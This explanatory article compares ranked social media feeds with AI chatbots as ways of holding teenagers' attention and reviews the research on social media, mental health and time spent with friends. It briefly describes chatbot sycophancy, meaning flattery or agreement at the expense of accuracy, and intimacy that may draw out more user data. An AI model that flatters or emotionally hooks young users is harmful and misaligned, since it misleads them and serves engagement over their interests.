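# What AI companies can learn from social media's effects on young users

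## How social media feeds and AI chatbots hold teenagers' attention

Social media services, such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, let people post material and look at what others post. AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, are programs that answer a user's messages in ordinary language. Most American teenagers now use both. Social media is older by well over a decade, and it has led to a large and disputed body of research on young users, a jury verdict, and settlements that require Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, to change how those services work for teenagers. Because chatbots have a much shorter record, researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies look to social media for guidance on them. How far that guidance applies depends partly on whether the two products hold a teenager's attention in the same way.

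Social media feeds and AI chatbots use different kinds of software. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a slide presentation on teenagers and AI, Michael Robb distinguishes software that sorts existing material, such as a TikTok or YouTube feed, from software that creates new text or images on request, such as ChatGPT.

### How a ranked feed chooses posts

Instagram began in 2010 as a single stream of photos, newest first. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, the company dropped that order because, as more people joined and shared more, most users could no longer see everything, including the posts they cared about. Software now ranks posts separately for each person.

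Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Instagram ranks posts from accounts a user follows. The software gathers the available posts and removes those that break Instagram's rules. A lightweight model then narrows them to about 700. Other models predict how the user will react, and the system uses their predictions to score roughly 500 posts and sort them from highest to lowest. The models predict whether the user will skip a post, share it in a direct message or turn the sound on, and how long they'll look at it. Some predictions cover the whole visit, such as how likely the first post is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session. A separate system picks suggested posts. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, its predictions include how long someone will stay in reels (short videos) after tapping on one.

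Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has explained how the predictions combine. A post rises, wrote Mosseri (2023), in *Instagram Ranking Explained*, with the likelihood that the user will act on it and with the weight Instagram gives to that kind of action. In simplified form:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

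Mosseri doesn't give the weights, so this example assumes 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 10 for a share. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 2% chance of a share, so its score is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35. Post B has a 20% chance of a like, the same 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.30 and ranks below A. Halving the weight on sharing puts B ahead, 0.275 to 0.25. The probabilities come from data, but people at the company choose the weights and can change them.

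As a teenager scrolls, the models learn from every pause, skip and like. If a 14-year-old lingers on videos about dieting, the predicted viewing time for similar videos goes up and the feed shows her more of them, regardless of why she lingered.

This is called engagement optimisation, which means choosing what a product shows or says to increase time spent, return visits or messages sent. Instagram's ranking also draws on surveys that ask people whether a post was worth their time, and Meta does the same on Facebook, using the answers to predict what else people will find worthwhile. But survey answers are presumably scarce compared with the constant supply of data from swipes and pauses.

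Four other features work alongside the ranking:

- Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the screen. A page that ends gives people a moment to decide whether to go on, and infinite scroll takes that moment away.
- Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it, so that continuing takes no action and leaving does. It also yields a clean measurement for the ranking models, namely how many seconds passed before the user swiped.
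- Notifications reach people who have already left. Drew Cingel, a communication researcher whom UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* quotes, describes the night-time version: the phone wakes a teenager who cares a great deal about what friends are saying, and she looks, reads further and gets stuck.
- Visible like counts put a public number on each post. The person who posted has a reason to come back and check it, and everyone else can compare it with their own. Likes feed the ranking too, since Mosseri lists how many a post has, and how quickly they arrive, among the signals.

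### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot generates its replies with a language model instead of selecting them from a stock of posts, as a social media feed does. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the app sends the model that message, the conversation so far and some instructions from the company that the user usually doesn't see. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

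A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation, so companies train it further on human ratings. In the standard method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores more highly. This training makes chatbots polite, clear and patient. It is also one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because raters often like agreement. A company can check the answer to a maths problem without asking a rater, but it has no such check for a reply to a teenager who has just fallen out with her best friend.

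Companies then add product features to the trained model. The model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an app with "memory" saves notes or old messages and adds them to the text the model reads. The chatbot can then ask on Thursday about an exam the user mentioned on Monday. A persona is a set of instructions to write as a particular character, with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, are built around personas and meant to act as a friend, partner or character. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are meant for many tasks, though some people confide in them too. A reply that ends in a question also invites another message.

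### Which mechanisms the two share

Chatbots most closely resemble social media feeds in having no built-in end point, and they will answer at any hour. Apps that message the user first also use notifications as social media does, and a message in the voice of a favourite character may well draw teenagers back more effectively than a notice that somebody has posted a photo.

A chatbot's follow-up question loosely resembles autoplay, since both offer a next step before the user has thought of stopping. But the next video plays by itself, whereas a conversation continues only if the user types something, and that small effort makes it easier to stop than in a feed.

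Feeds and chatbots are both tuned to human reactions, but a feed learns from what each user does, within minutes, and one of its explicit targets is keeping people on the app. Chatbots are trained on ratings from people who judge the quality of replies, typically in conversations that aren't their own. The resulting model is the same for everybody until memory and the conversation itself adapt it. A company can make a chatbot more like a feed by training it on whether users kept chatting or came back the next day. Its incentive to do so depends partly on how it makes money. A feed that carries advertisements between posts earns more the longer people scroll, and a chatbot that carries advertisements or charges by the message is in much the same position. On a flat subscription, a longer conversation earns the company nothing extra, and the company pays for the computing behind every reply.

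Other social media mechanisms have no real counterpart in chatbots. One is comparison with peers. Amanda Guyer, a developmental psychologist at UC Davis, brought teenagers into her laboratory with a parent and a friend, and found that the older ones were more likely to follow their peers than their parents. Guyer says social media widens the circle of people whose opinions matter to teenagers from a school or neighbourhood to anyone online. A chatbot adds one more voice to that circle, but it has no life of its own for teenagers to compare with theirs and no standing among their classmates. A private chat also has no likes, and classmates don't see it unless the user shares it. Adult strangers can't find a child through it either, a danger on social media that is separate from how it holds attention.

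Some products combine feeds and chatbots. Instagram, for example, includes Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, so a teenager can move from one to the other without leaving the app.

Unlike a feed, a chatbot replies to each user individually. Jingwen Zhang, a communication researcher, built chatbots that texted people exercise reminders with jokes and other persuasive touches. Although every participant knew a chatbot would be writing to them, some said afterwards that they had thought a person was texting. Those who got the persuasive messages also walked more than those who got plain reminders, so conversational style can change behaviour, at least for something as modest as a daily step count. Zhang's colleague Martin Hilbert and a group of students audited 59 chatbots and found that expressions of intimacy, such as emotional language and self-disclosure, had risen steeply. Hilbert's explanation is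 that intimacy gets users to share more data. He may be right, but an audit of replies can't reveal a motive, and training on the preferences of raters who like warmth would also make chatbots more intimate.

Roughly speaking, teenagers pay attention to other people when they use a feed and to the product itself when they use a chatbot. That is why research on chatbots focuses so much on emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company to the point of becoming distressed when it's unavailable.

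### How many teenagers use each

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 76% visited YouTube daily, 61% TikTok, 55% Instagram and 46% Snapchat. In all, 36% said they were on at least one of five platforms "almost constantly", with TikTok highest at 21%. Pew also asked about chatbots in more detail than it had before.

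The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, has run several surveys using other definitions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) covered AI companions, while *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covered all kinds of AI, including the summaries above Google results. Most recently, the nonprofit's October census of how young people spend their free time included AI (Common Sense Media, 2026).

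| Survey | Sample and date | What it covered | Ever used | Used daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% | 13% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 aged 13–17, 25 September–9 October 2025 | Ever using "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and how often | 64% | About 3 in 10 |
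| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, 18–26 March 2026 | "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" | 89% at 13–15, 92% at 16–17 | 29% of those aged 13–17 |
| Common Sense Media | 1,211 aged 9–17, published 27 October 2026 | Chatbots, companions and similar AI tools in free time | 77% of teenagers | No daily figure (47% at least weekly) |

The headline figure in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, so it doesn't show that most teenagers have an artificial friend. It is also higher than Pew's figure, from a few months later, for chatbots of any kind, even though companions should be a subset of chatbots. The samples differ, but the definition probably explains much of the gap. The survey told respondents that companions were "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with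 whenever you want". Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) notes that the survey distinguished these from assistants and homework tools, but Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that the category included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Respondents therefore had to decide for themselves whether their own chats counted.

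Narrower questions give much lower numbers than 72%. Thirteen percent of teenagers used companions daily, and 33% had ever used them for social interaction or relationships. In the Pew survey, only 9% had ever used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same Pew sample and reports that 57% of teenagers had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 16% for casual conversation. Twelve percent had used one for emotional support or advice, which is still a lot of teenagers.

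Chatbots and social media differ more in how many teenagers use them heavily than in how many use them at all. In Pew's figures, 16% of teenagers used chatbots several times a day or more, compared with 55% for TikTok and 60% for YouTube. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports similar findings from the October 2026 census. Teenagers who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour with it, and only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of the teenagers chose YouTube. Many of them may, as the institute suggests, use a chatbot as they would a search engine. These averages don't describe the atypical users who worry clinicians and courts.

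### Compulsive use, displacement and effect size

Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to control and continues despite harm. It differs from heavy use. One teenager may edit videos for four hours a day and stop without trouble, while another checks an app for forty minutes in total, in class and in bed, and can't leave it alone. Survey questions often measure only part of this. In March 2026, 20% of AI users surveyed by Common Sense Media, and 42% of daily users, said that a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard. Those answers might reflect compulsion, but they might equally reflect AI's usefulness, since plenty of people would say the same of a calculator or a car. The question didn't cover failed attempts to stop or harm from use.

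Displacement occurs when time on a product replaces other activities, such as seeing friends or sleeping. The October census put a typical teenager's entertainment screen time at about eight hours a day, which Common Sense Media describes as "leaving little time for other activities". That is plausible given the total, but the total doesn't show which activities were replaced. Watching TikTok for an hour instead of television is quite different from watching it instead of sleeping.

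Effect size is how large a difference is, as opposed to whether researchers can detect one. A common unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people vary. Suppose teenagers' sleep has an SD of one hour, and heavy users of some app sleep 12 minutes less than light users. The effect size is then 0.2 SD, which is too small to notice by comparing two people. The other common measure is the share of variation explained, which is the square of a correlation. A correlation of 0.1 between app use and low mood means that differences in use account for 1% of the variation in mood. A small average effect can arise because a product slightly harms nearly everyone, or because it seriously harms a few people and doesn't harm the rest.

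## What studies found about compulsive social media use and mental health

Depression, self-harm and suicide have risen among American teenagers since around 2012, and young people in many other Western countries have become less happy. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks social media is a substantial cause. Other researchers, including the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski, think the evidence for that is weak or mixed. The two camps cite many of the same studies, and much of their disagreement is about how to interpret small average correlations between social media use and poor mental health.

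They also tend to answer different questions. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask separately whether ordinary use is safe for a teenager today and whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s caused the rise in mental illness that followed. A product could harm some users without causing a national trend, and Haidt and Rausch accept that it is harder to prove what caused the trend.

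### What a small correlation can hide

In 2019 Amy Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of about 350,000 adolescents. The results of such an analysis can change depending on which questions researchers count as measuring well-being or technology use and which background factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski tried every defensible combination of these choices and reported all the results. Teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained no more than 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did.

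Orben and Przybylski published a second paper that year, using diaries in which teenagers recorded how they spent their day, and again found no meaningful link. Twenge, Blake and colleagues, including Haidt, replied in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (2020). They plotted data from the main survey behind the diary paper and found that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed. They also listed six decisions by Orben and Przybylski that had shrunk the result, starting with the use of a straight-line correlation.

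Depression can be twice as common among teenagers who use social media heavily, even if heavy use explains only 0.4% of the variation in depression. For example, a group of 1,000 teenagers might include 100 heavy users, 10 of whom are depressed (10%), and 900 others, 45 of whom are depressed (5%). The correlation between heavy use and depression is then about 0.066, and squaring it gives 0.0043, or roughly 0.4% of the variation. The figure is low because most of the depressed teenagers aren't heavy users and most of the heavy users aren't depressed.

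If heavy use caused the whole gap, five of the 100 heavy users would have depression they would otherwise have avoided. That would raise the rate among all 1,000 teenagers by half a percentage point. But those five would have a serious illness, and the same increase among the 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19 would mean more than 200,000 additional cases. If depression instead caused the heavy use, the correlation would be identical, but reducing use would prevent none of these cases.

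The result also depends on what researchers count as well-being. A 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Jeff Hancock and colleagues covered 226 studies and found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a combined well-being score. As Haidt and Rausch point out, the same meta-analysis found correlations of 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression, or about 3% and 2% of the variation. Their objection to the combined score seems fair, because if social media makes a teenager both more anxious and better connected to her friends, a combined score hides both effects.

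A straight line also fits the data badly if teenagers who never use social media do worse than those who use it a little. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* notes that many studies show this pattern, with well-being highest at about an hour a day of digital media and falling steadily after that. *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents* reports that Przybylski and a colleague found something similar among 120,115 British 15-year-olds. Moderate users, such as those on a smartphone for less than about two hours on a weekday, reported better well-being. Light use may not be the cause of the difference, because teenagers with no account may be isolated for other reasons.

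### Reverse causation and self-reported hours

Adolescents with a mental health condition spend about 50 minutes more a day on social media than others do, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. That gap could arise because social media makes teenagers ill, because mental illness leads them to spend more time on it (reverse causation), or both.

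Longitudinal studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can show which change came first. Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that when these studies find a link, they suggest that young people who already have problems use social media more or in different ways. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support this. They cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression, but concede that other studies find effects in both directions.

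A more recent study followed 1,200 children in Melbourne for a decade. Between the ages of 12 and 18, social media use was linked to small increases in mental health problems in both sexes, according to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals* (June 2026). The link was strongest for girls of 12 and 13, which fits Haidt's long-standing argument that early adolescence is a sensitive period.

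Even when researchers know which came first, a third factor could have caused both. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study has followed thousands of American children since they were nine or ten. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) used data on 4,754 of them and found that "urgency", a tendency to act rashly when feeling strong emotions, predicted more screen time at 12 to 15. Researchers had measured the trait at nine or ten, before most of the children used screens much. A child with high urgency might well have emotional problems in her teens even if she never used social media.

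Most studies rely on teenagers' own estimates of how many hours they spend on social media. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) call these estimates imprecise and prone to bias. If the errors are random, they make a real link look weaker than it is. But if depressed teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the errors can make a link appear where there is none. Better measurement could therefore strengthen or weaken the evidence for a link.

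An accurate total would still lump together a video call with a cousin and an hour of dieting videos.

### Compulsive use gives a stronger signal than hours

In a 2025 *JAMA* paper, Xiao and colleagues used the ABCD data to separate what they called addictive use from total screen time. They tracked 4,285 children's yearly answers to questions such as whether they had tried and failed to use social media less, or got upset when they couldn't use it. Nearly a third had rising addictive-use scores for social media or mobile phones from about age 11. Children with rising scores for social media were about twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as children whose scores stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not linked to suicidal behaviour.

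These results are stronger evidence that compulsion matters than that hours don't, though many people took them to show both. The screen-time measure dates from when the children were about ten and few had social media accounts, whereas the addictive-use scores come from their early teens. Television at ten would probably predict suicidal behaviour less well than distress about phones at thirteen.

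The questions also overlap with the outcome. Questionnaires on addictive use typically include a question about whether a person uses the apps to forget about problems, and a child with serious problems is more likely to say yes. The scores and the suicidal behaviour also cover overlapping years, so compulsive use may be a symptom of a child's trouble as well as a cause. Either way, compulsive use is a better warning sign for doctors than total screen time. Haidt and Rausch put the share of adolescents with addictive or problematic use at around 10%, and if harm is concentrated among them, the average effect across everyone will be small.

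### Experiments on campuses and apps

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in batches before opening to the public in September 2006. This created a natural experiment, because some students got access earlier than others for reasons outside the researchers' control. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with a large survey of student health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that hadn't. If mental health would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the difference is Facebook's effect.

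Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues calculate is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was strongest among students whose sex and age already put them at higher risk, and it grew with exposure. It was also larger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that students were comparing their social lives unfavourably with other people's. The researchers found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use was responsible.

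Facebook in 2004 was very different from Instagram now. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The study is therefore evidence that comparison with peers can do harm without ranked feeds or engagement optimisation, but it isn't evidence about the effects of those features. A private chatbot offers little opportunity for comparison with peers.

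Haidt and Rausch also cite studies of the spread of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. Most found that young people's mental health got worse as fast internet arrived, especially among girls and young women. These studies look at effects across whole populations, but fast internet also brought games, pornography and television on demand, so social media may not account for all of the decline.

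In deactivation experiments, researchers ask people to leave a platform and then measure how they feel. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Several co-authors worked for Meta, which supplied usage data, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

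Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. The Instagram effect was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it would need to be confirmed in another trial.

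Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. The trial therefore compared using Instagram with spending a little more time on TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and it provides little evidence about what happens when teenagers put their phones away. All participants were adults, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study.

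Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had not run an experiment. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental ones in no consistent direction, which is a good reason to be wary of the correlational studies on both sides of the debate.

*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. Cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28 SD, and raised well-being by 0.22 SD. These effects are several times as large as those in the Meta trial, perhaps because many smaller trials restricted more than one app, or because small trials with striking results are more likely to be published. Participants also knew whether they had cut back, and many will have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which may have influenced their answers.

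Burnell and colleagues concluded that the trials gave "only weak support" for restricting use. Haidt and Rausch use the same well-being figure, an improvement of 0.22 SD, to argue that cutting back could reduce depression among young adults by about a third. On a common well-being scale, about 7.7% of people fall below a score sometimes used to indicate depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 SD, about 5% would fall below it. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that people near the threshold gain as much as everyone else, and that a whole population would respond as volunteers did in short trials.

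Studies without random assignment can report much more impressive results. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to cut back on social media for a week, and their depression symptoms fell by about a quarter. In The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), several psychologists said the design allowed for bias. People who sign up for a detox probably expect to feel better, and nobody assigned a comparison group to carry on as usual.

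### The missing trials on under-18s

*We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* reviewed the trials of restricting social media use and found that they had excluded the young people whom bans would cover. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, one of the paper's authors says 40% of the experiments found that restriction did harm or had no effect, and some of the authors declare ties to social media companies. In Haidt and Rausch's evidence, the trial that comes closest to studying teenagers followed 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, whose depression and anxiety fell when they limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks.

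British researchers have started to test ways of reducing teenagers' social media use. The UK government commissioned pilots in which 13- to 17-year-olds lived with one of three restrictions, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study of their experiences and doesn't estimate an effect on mental health. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (2025) describes a randomised trial in schools in England and Wales that tested whether an app that uses peer support and rewards could get teenagers to use social media less. The registry listed the trial as completed in February 2026.

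The most informative trial is probably the IRL ("In Real Life") Trial in Bradford, which Orben helps to lead. Researchers plan to enrol pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 schools between September 2026 and March 2027 (ISRCTN, *The IRL Trial*, 2026). For six weeks, an app will limit half the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9 pm to 7 am. The other half will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, and the trial runs until May 2027. Until the results are published, claims about what would happen if 13-year-olds cut back on social media rest largely on studies of adults and correlational evidence.

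### Where Haidt and his critics disagree

Besides effect sizes, Haidt and Rausch cite reports from teenagers, parents and clinicians, documents from inside the companies, and direct harms that few people dispute, such as sexual extortion and unwanted advances. They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, under which the more probable side wins. They say that wrongly concluding social media is unsafe would mostly mean that children wait until 16 for an account, while the opposite mistake would leave millions exposed to harm.

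In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that trials finding small effects test the wrong thing, though he takes no position on how large the effects are. The trials measure what happens when someone quits after years of use, while the worry is about what happens when a child joins. They also last only weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. Finally, participants quit while their friends keep using it. If social life has moved online, a girl who deletes Instagram can't bring it back offline by herself, and she may lose touch with her friends.

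Haidt and Rausch describe a survey in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most of their campus would give up the app too, the students were willing to pay for that to happen.

Felton's argument shows that small trial effects can't refute a large effect on a whole generation, but it isn't evidence of one. That evidence has to come from studies of whole communities. The best-known of these, by Braghieri and colleagues, found a modest effect of 0.085 SD even though entire campuses joined Facebook at once. It's plausible that later, more absorbing products do more harm to younger teenagers over a longer time, but nobody has measured this directly.

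Critics also have evidence. A US National Academies report concluded in 2024 that published research didn't show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Mansfield and colleagues note that the link between technology use and well-being didn't strengthen between 2005 and 2017, though one might have expected it to as the products became more absorbing. Other influences look larger. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that, among girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from high to low social media use.

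Regional differences are hard to explain if social media simply makes young people unhappy. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out in that report's *Executive summary* that outside the West, young people's happiness hasn't fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. Haidt and Rausch counter that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The two findings use different measures, ages and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, if social media affects young people everywhere but with such different results, its effects must depend heavily on other factors.

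*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent official reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Heavy social media use probably does some harm on average, and more to some young people, likely including girls in early adolescence. Social media may have driven the rise in mental illness across the West, but this is unproven.

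### Lessons for research on chatbots

Mansfield and colleagues, including Przybylski, wrote their paper partly to stop AI researchers from repeating the mistakes of social media research. They single out "mono-causal technological determinism", or treating one technology as the explanation for a trend that has many causes. They recommend that researchers first find out how children actually use AI, then define the exact cause and effect they want to test, and move to randomised trials where these are ethical and practical. They also propose a shared list of possible harms graded by severity, and reviews that researchers keep updating as evidence comes in.

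Their most useful advice may be to stop counting hours. They think self-reported time is an even worse measure for AI than for social media, because AI is being built into so many other products. Total hours also don't distinguish between using ChatGPT for algebra and using it to talk about a break-up. Conversation logs would show the difference, and users in some countries have a legal right to a copy of their data, which they could donate to researchers. But the logs are far more intimate than a list of videos watched, so teenagers with the most to hide may be the least willing to share them.

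Reverse causation will be at least as big a problem. Lonely teenagers have an obvious reason to try a companion chatbot, so if a survey showed that companion users were lonelier than their classmates, we would learn very little about how the chatbot affected them.

Felton suggests randomising whole groups, such as schools, to study widespread access to generative AI. The case for this is weaker for companion chatbots than for social media, because a teenager who gives up a chatbot doesn't lose contact with her classmates. Randomising individuals should therefore measure the effects of chatbots more accurately than those of social media. It would still miss some effects on other people, such as a girl whose best friend now confides in a chatbot instead of in her.

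Researchers can still study people before they start using chatbots for emotional support, because relatively few teenagers have done so yet. They largely missed that chance with social media. Companies can also randomise single features, such as memory or messages that the chatbot sends first, to test whether a particular design makes users more dependent. Independent researchers can't do that without the company's help.

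### Acting before proof or repeating a panic

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben argues that fears about new technology run in a cycle. Adults become alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and before they have good evidence, the public has moved on to the next technology. Orben recalls a 1941 study that classified more than half of the children it examined as severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. AI fits the early stages of this cycle fairly well.

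Past panics are weak evidence that social media or chatbots are harmless. The fact that people were wrong about radio tells us little about a product with different features, and the best experiments on social media do find some harm. Haidt and Rausch add that parents today are reacting to changes they see in their own children, while those who feared comic books were reacting to distant crimes. That is a fair distinction, though parents in the 1940s presumably thought they saw their children change too.

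The history is more useful as a warning against hasty remedies. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am, and Mansfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that the law had no effect. They consider many calls for social media bans similarly reactive. In *Why I Changed My Mind About Age-Gating and Social Media Bans*, Odgers objects that age checks make everyone, including adults, give sensitive data to companies that haven't protected it. If she is right, a false alarm would do more harm than Haidt and Rausch allow. For chatbots, that harm would include cutting off a source of advice for teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

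Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms is too slow for the products it studies, and that companies benefit from the delay. Instead of having governments wait, they proposed public registers where people could report harms, testing possible remedies while research on causes continues, and requiring less evidence before acting. Their position is in tension with that of Mansfield and colleagues, who blame bad policy on weak evidence and would put more weight on getting the causal research right first.

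The disagreement is easier to resolve for some measures than for others. Moderate evidence of harm should be enough to justify switching off a chatbot's unprompted messages to 14-year-olds at night, because they would lose little and the change is easy to reverse. Barring all under-16s from chatbots should require much more evidence, because they would lose homework help as well as companions. A government that is unsure could first introduce a restriction at randomly chosen schools, which would protect some pupils immediately and show within a year or so whether to extend it to the others.

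## Whether social media replaced time with friends and sleep

If social media harms some teenagers, one possible reason is displacement, meaning that it takes time away from something better. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) describes a version of this claim in which social media replaces time spent face to face, particularly with close friends and family, and well-being falls as a result. Displacement can explain the harm only if both parts of the claim are true.

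Three rival accounts explain some of the same facts:

- Online contact adds to offline contact, because teenagers who message each other also arrange to meet.
- Social media replaces television and other things people mostly do alone. Hall, Johnson and Ross (2019), in *Where Does the Time Go?*, draw this expectation from research on older media. A new medium tends to replace whatever served the same purpose, as television replaced trips to the cinema in the 1950s, and it mostly takes unstructured free time.
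- Lonely teenagers go online more. People who are already isolated may turn to social media to distract themselves, escape or connect, according to *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*.

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, did much of the work that casts doubt on displacement, so several of the studies below aren't fully independent of one another.

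### Four decades of data on time with friends

American teenagers see their friends less than they used to. *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents* (Twenge, Spitzberg and Campbell, 2019) analysed surveys of 8.2 million teenagers and new college students from 1976 to 2017. College-bound students in their last year of high school spent an hour less a day with their peers in 2016 than in the late 1980s. Homework, extracurricular activities and paid work don't explain the drop, since time spent on the first two changed little and paid work declined. In her summary for The Conversation, *Teens have less face time with their friends*, Jean Twenge reports that 52% of final-year students met friends almost every day in the late 1970s, compared with 28% in 2017.

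Newer figures show a similar trend. Pandey (2026) reports in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* that socialising among Americans aged 15 to 24 fell from an hour a day to 35 minutes over the past 20 years, based on time diaries.

Social media did not start the decline in face-to-face time. Hall's review of the evidence, described in the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022), found that face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia was already falling well before social media arrived. Twenge bases her case on the drop speeding up after 2010. Big Think reports that American 10th-graders, who are mostly 15 or 16, went out with friends 2.5 times a week in 1996, 2.3 times a decade later and 1.5 times by 2020, before the pandemic. Weekly outings therefore fell by 0.02 a year in the first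 period and nearly 0.06 a year in the second.

The decline in time with friends sped up as smartphones spread, which suggests a link, but much else changed too. Pandey lists remote work, bigger homes with larger televisions, food delivery, and the closure of libraries, coffee shops and churches. The decline also extends to every generation, including people who didn't use Instagram as teenagers. *Screen-Free Time With Friends to Promote Face-to-Face Peer Interaction*, the protocol for a Danish trial, reports that the share of 11-year-old boys in Denmark who saw friends more than once a week fell from 72% in 2009 to 40% in 2021, while the share of girls fell from 71% to 60%. The pandemic presumably accounts for some of that. But the larger fall among boys weakens the case for blaming social media in particular, since the evidence that it causes harm is mostly stronger for girls.

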